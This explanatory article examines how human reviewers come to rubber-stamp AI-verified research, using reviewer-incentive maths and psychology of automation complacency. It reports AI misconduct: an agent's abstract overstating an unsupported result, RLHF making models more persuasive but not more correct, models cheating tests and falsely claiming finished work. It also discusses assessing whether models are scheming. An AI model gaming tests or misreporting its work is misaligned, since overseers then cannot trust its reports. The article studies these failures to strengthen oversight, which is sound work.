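# Human rubber-stamping of AI-verified research

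## What a final human check on AI-verified research is

AI systems now write research code, run experiments, draft papers and prove theorems, and other automated tools check their output. A person usually still has to approve the result before anyone relies on it, and that approval is the final human check. A reviewer is rubber-stamping if they approve the result without independent judgment, which means a verdict that rests on their own examination and could have differed from the tool's.

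Both lawmakers and companies rely on this check. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says Claude "leads" a task when the "human supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs", and reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that this definition does not require the human to understand the outputs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn more generally in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

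### From experiment to approval

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, reported five runs of a system that carries out whole studies with almost no human involvement. In the last run, number 018, an AI agent built on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol chose its own research question, which was whether satellite embeddings help to match wetlands with similar water regimes. An embedding here is a list of numbers that a model computes from a year of satellite data about a place. The agent planned to match wetlands using public data on terrain, surface water and drainage, then add the embeddings and measure the improvement. It also planned null controls, which repeat the analysis with shuffled embeddings and with other random seeds. A shuffled embedding carries no information about the wetland it is assigned to, so if it improves the match as much as the real one does, the improvement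 can't be attributed to the information in the embeddings.

The agent had a draft after just under twelve hours of active work, and two verifiers checked it. A verifier is any automated tool that checks the work, such as a test suite, an AI reviewer or a proof checker. The first was a script that regenerates every reported number, table and figure from the stored records. The second was an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which re-ran the study on a copy of those records and read the paper. The regenerated paper matched the submitted one byte for byte, and refitted models reproduced the archived predictions exactly. A result like this is a pass report, the verifier's statement that the work succeeded.

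The paper's main claim did not hold up. The null controls had produced changes as large as those from the real embeddings. Before the results came in, the agent had written a rule that called for a qualification in this case, but the abstract presented the improvement without it. The AI reviewer flagged this, and the agent restated its main result to say that an increment due to the embeddings "was not established". The revised paper did not go back to the reviewer. The one human involved set an access key, opened a terminal and did nothing else during the run.

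Suppose instead that the AI reviewer overlooks the controls, and that a researcher has to approve the paper before her group builds on it. She has the paper, a script that ran cleanly, a favourable review, and a folder of records that includes the control results. The claim in the abstract is now a silent error, which is an error in work that has received a pass report. Her approval should certify that the claim follows from the numbers and that the comparison answers the question, and it should mean that she would have refused if she had found otherwise. It need not certify that the numbers reproduce, because the script has established that better than she could.

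### Where trust in a verifier ends

Her group could instead add a second AI reviewer to check the first, but somebody would then need a reason to trust the second. Adding reviewers without end gives no grounds for confidence, and neither does using two models to check each other. The only other possibility is that the chain ends at something people have checked by different means. Fujimura had two further models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, grade the five final papers. Their overall scores averaged 5.4 and 4.1 on a ten-point scale, and Fujimura calls the scores uncalibrated because nobody had compared them with human decisions. A third model's scores could match either set without showing that any of the scores track quality.

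In mathematics, the chain of checks does end. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and a small program called the kernel verifies every step. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how, once people have verified that the formal statement matches what they intended, the correctness of the proof depends only on the kernel. An AI assistant helped write the paper's Lean code, and the authors reviewed the statements against the original results. Because the kernel checked the assistant's proofs, the authors had to trust only the kernel, which is small enough for specialists to inspect, and their own reading of the statements.

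Confidence in all the automated checks ultimately rests on human checks of this sort. For a test suite, that check is somebody's comparison of the tests with the requirements. For an AI reviewer, it would be a trial on papers whose errors people had already found on their own. But if the people whose verdicts calibrate an AI reviewer were going along with a similar tool, the calibration measures little more than the tool's agreement with itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on handing AI safety research to AI agents, makes a related objection to training those agents on human feedback, arguing that on tasks that are hard to supervise, "human approval does not indicate correctness".

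### What each verifier leaves to the human

A test suite covers only the requirements that someone thought to test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) studied AI agents that search for ways to correct ten known kinds of misbehaviour in language models. The study measured mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following to see whether a correction damaged the model's other abilities. The paper acknowledges that a correction could damage an ability it didn't measure and still pass. People who work with tests every day can forget what the tests leave out. Mitchell and colleagues cite a finding that experienced developers who oversee coding agents assume code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which check components one at a time.

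Tests may miss most of what matters in research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent with six days and $3,000 of model credits. The papers' original authors then graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering, which is the kind of work that tests can score. But the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6, and complained among other things that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Still, it is hard to see how a test suite could have caught this problem, since no fixed metric settles which hypothesis is worth testing or what evidence would decide it.

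An AI reviewer can often find such faults. In Fujimura's five runs it raised 40 findings, and the leading ones concerned interpretation. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The human still has to catch the errors that the AI reviewer shares with the author. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both. But if both learned the same mistaken rule of thumb from similar training data, they miss the same errors, so the figure stays near 20% and the second favourable review adds almost no evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* treats weighing such correlated evidence as a problem that existing methods do not solve. Fujimura used a reviewer from a different model family, which helps only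 to the extent that the two families miss different errors.

A proof checker leaves much less, and what it leaves is easy to state: does the formal statement say what the mathematician meant? *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) works through the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." (A compact set of real numbers is one that is closed and bounded.) A faithful version says that for a compact, nonempty set K and a function f continuous on K,

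∃x ∈ K such that ∀y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

In words, one point x beats or equals every other. Another version leaves out "nonempty" and is false, because the empty set contains no point at which a maximum could occur. A third swaps the quantifiers:

∀y ∈ K, ∃x ∈ K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

This means only that each point has some point at least as high, which is trivially true because x can be y itself. The false version does limited harm as long as somebody demands a proof, because the kernel will reject every attempt. The swapped version has a valid proof, which the kernel accepts at once, so the check doesn't reveal that the statement has nothing to do with the theorem.

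The version without "nonempty" is also the word-for-word translation of the English sentence. Mathematicians take the condition for granted, so comparing the two texts will not settle which version is faithful; the reader has to know the sentence's purpose. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists other ways an automatic translation into Lean can differ from its source, including added conditions, reversed implications and a weakened conclusion, and also concludes that a successful proof is not enough evidence by itself.

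### Three failures behind one approval

The researcher with the wetland paper can go wrong in three ways. First, she may approve it without opening the folder of control results, because the script ran cleanly, the review is favourable and other papers are waiting. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people who use AI agents, who must confirm so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they confirm. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

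Or she opens the folder, sees that the shuffled embeddings did about as well as the real ones, and finds this odd, but defers to the AI reviewer because she assumes it would have objected if the result mattered. If she would have rejected the claim on her own, this is over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI advice that one could have rejected unaided.

A reviewer may also read everything carefully, with no inclination to defer, but not know what a null control is for. She then cannot tell whether the research used one properly. Her verdict rests on her own examination, but on this point it could not have differed from the verifier's, so it is not an independent judgment either. More time or a sterner reminder would not help her. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, accordingly lists "limited attention and throughput" and "expertise-limited verification"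 as separate bottlenecks in human supervision, although Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) argued that habitually leaving work to machines erodes expertise.

The record is the same whichever of these happened. Programmers usually submit a change to a code base as a pull request, a proposal that somebody reviews before it is merged. The log then shows a name, a time and the word "approved", and the entry is the same when the reviewer has spent an hour examining the change hard and competently.

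Long before language models, psychologists studied people who supervise machines. They use the term "automation complacency" for monitoring a reliable machine less than its possible failures warrant. The definition in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* also requires that the insufficient monitoring lead to performance failures. Someone who rarely checks a very reliable tool may be using their attention sensibly, so calling them complacent requires a standard for how much checking the risk warranted. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and it affects experts as well as novices.

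Automation bias is following a machine's advice over other evidence, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, who call following bad advice a commission error and missing an unflagged problem an omission error. A pass report can lead to both, since it recommends acceptance and raises no flag. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that in medicine the bias is strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal, and a pass report is that kind of advice.

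The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they keep watch. It occurs even when there is no machine to trust. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace research on it to Mackworth's 1948 experiments and give three possible causes: the watcher becomes worse at telling signals from background, becomes more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, or stops paying attention to the source.

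The vigilance decrement comes from time on task, whereas complacency comes from a machine's good record, a distinction that *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* draws for pilots. A rested reviewer can therefore be complacent about the first pull request of the morning, while one with no automated help can suffer the decrement by noon. Complacency and automation bias are harder to distinguish. Roughly, complacency reduces how much evidence a person gathers, and bias skews how they weigh it against the machine's advice. Omission errors make this distinction less clear, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both. None of the three terms covers a reviewer who looks carefully but lacks the knowledge to tell whether the work is correct.

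### Why an approval rate shows nothing

Suppose 1,000 results arrive with pass reports, and 20 of them contain silent errors. One reviewer approves all 1,000. A second examines each result and rejects 18 of the 20 bad ones and none of the sound ones. A third rejects 18 at random, which on average removes less than one of the errors. The second and third reviewers have the same approval rate, 98.2%. The first reviewer's 100% rate doesn't prove that she failed to check the results, because a perfect reviewer would also approve everything in a batch with no errors.

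The value of the check lies in what it does to the approved pile. Before anyone looked, 98% of the results were sound. After the first reviewer the figure is still 98%; after the second it is 980 out of 982, or 99.8%. In symbols, when approval follows automatically from a pass report,

P(sound | passed and approved) = P(sound | passed),

and the human step has added nothing to anyone's confidence. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless". As evidence about the work it is, though it still settles who answers for the result.

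Calculating these figures requires knowing where the errors are, which nobody knows in real work. The remedy is to add seeded errors, which are errors placed in the work on purpose. The catch rate is the share of errors put before a checker that the checker finds. For a final human check, the seeded errors must be of a kind that the verifier misses. If the test suite would have stopped them, the catch rate measures performance on a task that the human never faces.

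A catch rate also needs a companion figure, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make this argument about vigilance research with the help of signal detection theory, which separates two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell signal from background. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. With H for the share of errors flagged and F for the share of sound work flagged by mistake, the standard formula is

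d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who flags 80% of seeded errors and 10% of sound results has a d′ of about 2.1. If the same reviewer later flags 50% of the errors and 1.7% of the sound results, d′ is still about 2.1. The catch rate has dropped by 30 points with no loss of ability; the reviewer has become slower to object. Anyone who saw only the catch rate might prescribe training in error-spotting to a person who needed encouragement to speak up.

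Seeded errors can also help distinguish the three failures if the experimenter varies the conditions. One group can review the work with the pass report, and a comparable group can review the same work without it. If the second group finds many more of the errors, the first group's judgment was suppressed by the pass report, and a log of which files they opened will help show whether they didn't look or looked and deferred. If reviewers with no pass report and ample time still miss the errors, they cannot tell that the work is wrong, and closer attention will not improve the check.

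## How pass reports, volume and cost change the incentive to look

A competent, well-meaning reviewer can have a strong reason to read less once a verifier has passed the work. In an invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 results, of which 20 are wrong. The verifier catches 18 of the wrong ones and rejects none of the sound ones, so 982 results reach the reviewer with pass reports, and two of them contain silent errors. The reviewer catches 40% of the errors in the work she reads. If she reads all 982 results, she removes 0.8 errors on average, or about one for every 1,230 results. The share of sound results rises from 99.80% to 99.88%.

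Without the verifier, she would have found eight errors in 1,000 results, or one in every 125. Her skill is the same in both cases, but with the verifier she finds about a tenth as many errors for the same amount of reading. The true fraction may be even lower, because this estimate assumes that she catches 40% of the errors the verifier missed, and people may tend to miss those errors too.

### When reading pays

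Whether one error per 1,230 readings is worth the trouble depends on what an error costs. Write q for the share of passed results that are wrong, h for the reviewer's catch rate and r for the minutes she needs to read one result. An error that she finds takes R minutes to repair, and an error that escapes costs somebody c minutes later. Reading one result saves hq(c − R) minutes on average, so it pays when

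c − R > r / (hq).

If reading takes ten minutes, it is worthwhile in the example only if an escaped error would waste about 205 hours more than a repair takes. Before the verifier was introduced, the figure was about 21 hours. An error in a finding that several groups build on could easily waste more than 205 hours of work, but a mislabelled axis won't.

The reviewer can also choose how long to read. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from search theory, in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes, if there is one, is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error. Each extra minute brings less than the one before, so the reviewer should stop when another minute costs more than it saves. She shouldn't start at all if q is below

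q† = κ / (c − R).

With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, this threshold is about 0.85%. Without the verifier, 2% of the results in the example are wrong, and the reviewer does best to read each one for about 4.3 minutes. With it, 0.2% are wrong, and her best reading time is zero. Fewer errors still get through when she reads nothing and relies on the verifier, at two per 1,000 results, than the eight or nine she would miss by reading each result for 4.3 minutes without it.

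In Lijo's model, a reviewer whose trust exactly matches the agent's reliability reads nothing below the threshold. This saves her time, but she hasn't checked that work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, argues for a common view that is awkward to reconcile with this result, that the strength of a human check depends entirely on whether the reviewer's trust matches the agent's actual reliability.

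Someone other than the reviewer often bears the consequences of an escaped error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming a code change as a cost-benefit decision and says that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. With Lijo's numbers, a reviewer who expects to lose only 60 of the 600 minutes herself has a personal threshold of 10%, so she would skip the reading even without a verifier.

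In *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), a formal model of academic peer review, AI also changes who does the reviewing. Reviewers can decline an invitation, accept it and do the work, or accept it and use AI to shirk. As AI improves, shirking becomes more attractive than declining, so less conscientious people who used to decline now accept. Average effort falls even though more reviewers are available.

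Reviewers may also believe that errors are rarer than they are. Lijo calculates that, when the true error rate is more than ten times the threshold, a reviewer who puts it at a tenth of its true value appears to save about 12 minutes per result but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the effects of missed errors are counted. A reviewer who overestimates the rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes, so it is better to overestimate than to underestimate.

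Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each of a set of business briefs. When its instructions gave the drafter's error rate as a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When they gave the true rate, it let none through. An AI model's behavior under explicit costs is weak evidence about people, but the experiment shows that a false belief about reliability can be enough to produce the effect.

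### What a streak of passes is evidence of

Nobody hands the reviewer the value of q, so she has to estimate it from experience. The textbook method starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a long streak counts heavily against high values of p. After n passes and no failures, the expected failure rate is

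1 / (n + 2).

The estimate is one half before any trials, about 8% after ten clean trials and 0.1% after 998. It falls to Lijo's 0.85% threshold after 116 clean trials, but being 95% confident that the true rate is that low takes about three times as many.

People act on much shorter streaks than this. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy, recounts a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in 2015. Track workers had walked back from a job without incident while trains were running, and they assumed they could do the same after lunch. By the formula, one success lowers the expected failure rate only from a half to a third. The first walk was still a real test of their assumption, because a train could have come while they were on the track.

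A streak of pass reports may not even be evidence of the right kind. Let v be the rate of errors that the verifier can detect, and u the rate of errors that it can't. The verifier passes a result with an undetectable error exactly as it passes a sound one, so the chance of n passes in a row is

(1 − v)ⁿ,

which does not contain u. After 998 passes, the expected value of v has fallen to 0.1%, and the expected value of u is whatever it was at the start. With a uniform prior, it is still one half.

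A streak of pass reports carries some indirect information about u if a system that rarely makes detectable errors also rarely makes undetectable ones. It probably does, and that is a reasonable guess, but how closely the two rates are related is an assumption that the reviewer can't test by collecting more pass reports.

To learn about u directly, she needs observations that could have contradicted the verifier, such as her own reading, a failed replication or a complaint from someone who used the result. Her own reading is weaker evidence than it seems, because she can miss errors. Starting from a uniform prior, ten clean readings would lower her estimate of u to about 8% if she caught every error, but only to about 20% if she caught 40% of them.

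Reading therefore has value beyond the errors it removes. *Dynamic Monitoring* (2026), an economics paper, models a person who decides when to inspect an agent while conditions change out of sight, and who gets data only by inspecting. Wanting to learn gives this person a reason to keep inspecting, which deters the agent from misbehaving. The deterrence may not carry over to AI systems, but the need to inspect to get data does. A reviewer who stops reading because q is below her threshold cannot tell when an update to the AI system pushes q back above it.

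### Six hours of attention

A reviewer who wants to read everything may not have the time. If she has 360 minutes a day for the task, she can spend half an hour on each result when 12 arrive, but only a minute on each when 360 arrive. The table applies Lijo's search formula to a reviewer who catches 40% of errors in ten minutes.

| Results per day | Minutes for each | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 30 | 78% |
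| 36 | 10 | 40% |
| 360 | 1 | 5% |

Someone who approves 360 results a day on this schedule is close to rubber-stamping, however hard she concentrates. She could instead read 12 of them properly. By the formula, skimming finds about twice as many errors, because 5% of the errors in 360 results is more than 78% of the errors in 12. But the formula assumes that the first minute with a result is the most productive, and a reviewer of research usually spends her first minutes working out what the study did. If she needs five minutes before she can notice anything wrong, skimming all 360 finds nothing. She would then do better to read some of them in full and say that she hasn't read the others.

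Employers also have a reason to cut reading time, because once AI can draft in seconds, nearly all the time left to save is reading time. If a task takes 90 minutes by hand and reading the AI's draft takes 30, AI can make the work at most three times faster, however quickly it drafts. Lijo applies the same reasoning to GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, and finds that review time alone limits the speed-up from GPT-5, released in 2025, to 3.6 times.

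More accurate AI won't necessarily leave less for people to read, because accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation called READY, in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. If those are shares of a day's 360 results, they come to 141 or 107 readings, with about 2.6 or 3.4 minutes for each.

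Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates hold steady, since this may mean that attention is waning, but it may also mean only that the queue has grown. At 360 results a day, a reviewer averages one minute per result whether exhausted or fresh, and a rest break wouldn't change that.

### How rare errors raise the bar for objecting

Rarity matters even to a reviewer who reads everything, because it affects what she should do when something looks odd. According to signal detection theory, she should object when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong result as from a sound one, where

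β = (number of sound results / number of wrong results) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Suppose a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. In the invented example, there are 49 sound results for every wrong one before the verifier, so β is about 1 and she should object as soon as the evidence fits an error slightly better than it fits a sound result. After the verifier, there are 490 sound results for every wrong one, so β is 9.8 and she needs evidence ten times as strong.

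If her sensitivity (d′) is 2 in both cases and the evidence follows a normal curve, as is usually assumed, her best policy is to flag 84% of errors and 16% of sound results before the verifier, and 44% of errors and 1.6% of sound results after it. Her catch rate almost halves even though she follows the theory exactly. Even at the stricter standard, she makes about 18 mistaken objections for every correct one, which must be hard to keep up among colleagues who want their work approved.

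A reviewer in this position may see that the shuffled embeddings in a wetland study did as well as the real ones, and not pursue it. This looks like deference to the verifier, and it is partly a correct use of the verifier's record. How much of it is correct depends on whether her estimate of the error rate includes errors the verifier can't detect. If she based her estimate on a streak of pass reports and it is ten times too low, the same policy catches only about 10% of errors. Psychologists have run many experiments on how far people shift their standards when errors are rare.

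### Why a second checker may not help

Organisations that doubt one check often add another, which gives each checker a reason to relax and rely on the other. This is a free-rider problem, and Lijo's model can be extended to show how severe it might be.

Before any verifier has seen the 1,000 results, 2% are wrong and one reviewer would do best to spend 4.3 minutes on each. If two equally good reviewers search independently, the search formula implies that the chance of an error getting past both depends only on the total time they spend. If both care about the full harm from a missed error, the best total is still 4.3 minutes per result, so the second reviewer saves the first some time but catches no additional errors. If each assumes that the other has already spent the 4.3 minutes, neither reads the results at all.

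Adding a second reviewer weakens the check if the two share responsibility. When each bears half of the net cost of an escaped error, the combined reading time that either has any reason to supply drops to about 0.8 minutes, and the share of results with an escaped error doubles from 0.85% to 1.7%.

The same thing can happen between people and software. Engineers may leave difficult cases out of a test suite because a person will read the results anyway, while that person reads lightly because the results have passed the suite. Both are acting sensibly given what they believe about the other check. They could correct that belief if they knew how much the other check caught, but that information is often missing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* discusses reports of systems that produce large amounts of code subject to human approval, and points out that the volume does not show how deeply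 people reviewed the code or whether they changed any verdict.

### Complacency or sensible sampling?

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people who monitor machines less closely are complacent, and the same question applies to a reviewer who reads less for reasons like these. Raja Parasuraman, who wrote *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* with Dietrich Manzey, and others who share his approach treat reduced monitoring of reliable automation as a failing with identifiable causes, such as competing tasks.

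Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that nobody can prove complacency without first specifying what an ideal operator would do. A person with several displays to watch will sometimes be looking at one when another shows a fault, even if she divides her attention perfectly. Missed faults alone therefore don't show that she was monitoring too little. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that to call the behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the problem may lie in the system's design.

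In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing standard for how often people should check an automated system. They reanalysed an experiment in which 24 people kept a simulated aircraft on course, managed its fuel and watched four gauges, while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. An automated system corrected most of the gauge faults, but of the 16 in each ten-minute block it missed two for a high-reliability group and seven for a low-reliability group. The model's best strategy was almost the same for both groups: look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds.

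The high-reliability group looked at the gauges less often than this, and less often than the other participants, which seems to support Parasuraman. But by the eighth of the twelve blocks they were monitoring about as well as everyone else. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which should increase as people spend longer with a reliable machine. Although the group was looking more often, it still detected a smaller share of faults than the others did.

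However, Bagheri and Jamieson's ideal strategy depends on how missed faults are penalized. They scored monitoring by the share of faults missed, so missing two out of two counted as much as missing seven out of seven, and the best strategy barely changed with reliability. If every missed fault carries the same penalty, as in Lijo's model, then two faults justify less monitoring than seven, and the high-reliability group may have been right to look less. We have to decide how heavily to penalize a missed fault before we can judge whether these operators were complacent.

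The pattern of misses also can't establish whether people are slacking off or weighing the consequences of a missed fault. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model, built on the principles of neural networks, that reproduces the basic complacency effect and the influence of changing reliability. The model does neither, so the same pattern in people is weak evidence for either explanation.

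A better test would change the stakes or the error rate and measure how much people check. A reviewer who is sampling sensibly should read more when errors matter more, or when she learns that the verifier is missing more of them, while a complacent reviewer would read about as much as before. Lijo proposes such a test to find out why management consultants who used AI on a task it handled badly were faster and more often wrong. They may have trusted the AI too much or judged that little was at stake in an experiment, and the published data fit both explanations.

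In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey ran a similar experiment, in which 24 participants operated a simulated plant with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, alarms failed to sound for some participants, while the rest were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the failures became less complacent about alarms, but no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses.

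The participants may have been sampling sensibly, since they had evidence that the alarms could fail but no such evidence about the diagnoses. Or they may have been complacent about each function until they had a bad experience with it. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could tell participants how often the diagnoses are wrong and see whether they check more of them. With reviewers of AI research, the experimenter could announce a higher error rate for some batches than for others, leave the pass reports unchanged, and compare how long reviewers spend on the underlying records.

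## Why the errors that reach the human may be the ones humans miss

A reviewer who catches 70% of all errors may catch far fewer of those that a verifier has missed. Suppose an AI system's work contains 100 errors and the verifier misses ten. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the verifier's, she catches seven of the ten and misses three. If she catches only 20% of the errors that the verifier missed, she misses eight. Her catch rate across all 100 errors would still be 70% if she could catch 68 of the 90 that the verifier caught.

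| Her misses and the verifier's | Found among the 90 the verifier catches | Found among the 10 it misses | Errors that escape both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 63 | 7 | 3 |
| Mostly the same errors | 68 | 2 | 8 |
| Never the same errors | 60 | 10 | 0 |

In every row, she would score about 70% on a random sample of errors, so seeded errors have to be the kind the verifier misses.

### Why two checkers can miss the same errors

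The reviewer and the verifier can miss the same errors without influencing each other, because some errors may be hard for both to find. Suppose 80 of the 100 errors are easy and 20 are hard. The verifier misses two easy errors and eight hard ones, while the reviewer misses 15% of easy errors and 90% of hard ones. Their overall catch rates are still 90% and 70%. But on average, 0.3 easy errors and 7.2 hard ones escape both, a total of 7.5 instead of the three expected if their misses were independent.

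Write a for the verifier's chance of missing a given error and b for the reviewer's. Averaged over all the errors,

P(both miss) = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b).

The product of the averages is 10% × 30%, or 3%. The covariance measures how much the same errors tend to be hard for both the AI and the human, and in this example it adds 4.5 percentage points.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000), used a related model to study combining several ways of finding faults in programs. How well the combination works depends on how good each technique is and on how their misses are related. They built on earlier work which concluded that even when teams write versions of a program independently, it is unreasonable to expect the versions to fail independently.

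The covariance can also be negative, in which case the two checks together miss fewer errors than multiplying their miss rates suggests. For example, a proof checker catches every invalid step but can't detect that the formal statement is the wrong one, while a mathematician may overlook a bad step on page 40 but notice the wrong statement immediately.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) tested detection software on old mammograms that human readers had passed as clear, including those of 31 women who were later found to have cancer. The software marked 10 of the 11 cancers labelled FN, presumably false negatives that a reader should have seen. It marked only 5 of the 20 labelled MS, which in this field normally means minimal signs. The software therefore found many of the cancers that people had missed, but did badly on what were probably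 the faintest ones.

Nineteen radiologists also read the images with and without the software. With it, they flagged 42.1% of cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also flagged 23.9% of the cancer-free cases instead of 16.9%. On these pooled figures, d′ is about 0.5 in both conditions. The software seems to have made the radiologists more likely to flag a case, but not much better at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

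A tool can also cause people to miss what it misses. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports that in earlier studies, people reading mammograms with computer help made more errors when the computer was wrong. An employer could remove this kind of dependence by having the reviewer record her verdict before she sees the pass report, but that wouldn't help with errors that are hard for both her and the AI to catch.

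### How AI research could mislead without sabotage

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, argues that the way developers train AI systems adds to the problem. The paper criticises a plan for AI agents to gradually take over alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. People and agents would combine the results into an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the developer would deploy the model, which would then help to assess its successor.

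Bowkis and colleagues assume that none of the agents doing the research is scheming. They argue that the assessment could still be confidently wrong.

Their argument begins with tasks that people judge badly even when they try: "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed". A task can meet the first part of this definition without meeting the second. Nobody can state exact criteria for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people do it reliably. Criteria are also hard to state for judging how far an experiment on a small test model applies to a much more capable one, and people may get this wrong in consistent ways.

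The paper's evidence for this is mostly historical. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until experiments and relativity led physicists to abandon it. The example shows that attentive experts can share a mistake, but not how often they would do so when judging AI research.

Psychology offers more systematic evidence. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list known distortions in human judgement, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number skews an estimate, and stopping a search at the first acceptable answer. They believe these distortions contaminate the feedback that companies use to train AI. They note that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgements of open-ended text, so we can only guess how much the distortions affect research review.

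### What training on approval does to errors

The next premise is that agents learn from human approval. Training reduces the kinds of errors that reviewers notice, but it doesn't correct the kinds they miss and can even reward them. The remaining errors are therefore mostly ones that reviewers tend to miss.

The earlier example of 100 errors shows this if we leave out the verifier. The reviewer notices 70 of the errors. Suppose training removes nine-tenths of those 70 and none of the other 30. She then notices seven of the remaining 37, so her catch rate has fallen from 70% to 19% although she is as skilled as before.

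But 30 errors get past her both before and after training. Concentrating the errors where she is weakest makes her review less useful without making the approved work any worse. It does harm if people misread her results, for instance if her manager sees that she now finds seven errors instead of 70 and concludes that few remain. Training also does harm if it creates new errors that she can't see, and the paper suggests that pressure for approval could make errors increasingly hard to spot.

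Some experimental evidence supports this stronger claim. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method in which a model learns to produce answers that people prefer. People then judged the model's answers to questions about texts and its solutions to programming problems. The training made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs.

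Nobody had told the model to mislead. For the question-answering task, the reward came from data on which chatbot answers people generally like. But the judges had only about three to ten minutes for each answer, and the models are now old. The study shows that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people with little time to check them. It did not test expert reviewers with a day to spend on a research paper.

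It is also unclear how much this applies to research agents. Scientists write to please referees too, and the claim that AI research is optimised for approval "to a greater extent" is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. If developers instead reward an agent for passing tests, its errors should be concentrated in what the tests don't cover, and a person may be well placed to see those. The reward may also come from another AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reports that this method works even when the AI giving feedback and the AI receiving it started out as the same model. Using the same model is convenient for developers, but it seems likely to pass on any blind spot the model has.

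Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes that no human author would make. An agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer may not think to check file names, though she could easily learn to. Bowkis and colleagues also cite failures in recent models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that capable models produce misleading work, but they are weak evidence that the errors are hard to find, since the paper says that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

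### Ten papers with one assumption

The assessment could be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

For example, suppose that before reading the papers, the reviewer thinks the model is as likely to be scheming as not. Each study is certain to give a reassuring result if the model is not scheming, and has a 50% chance of giving one if it is. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the probability of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

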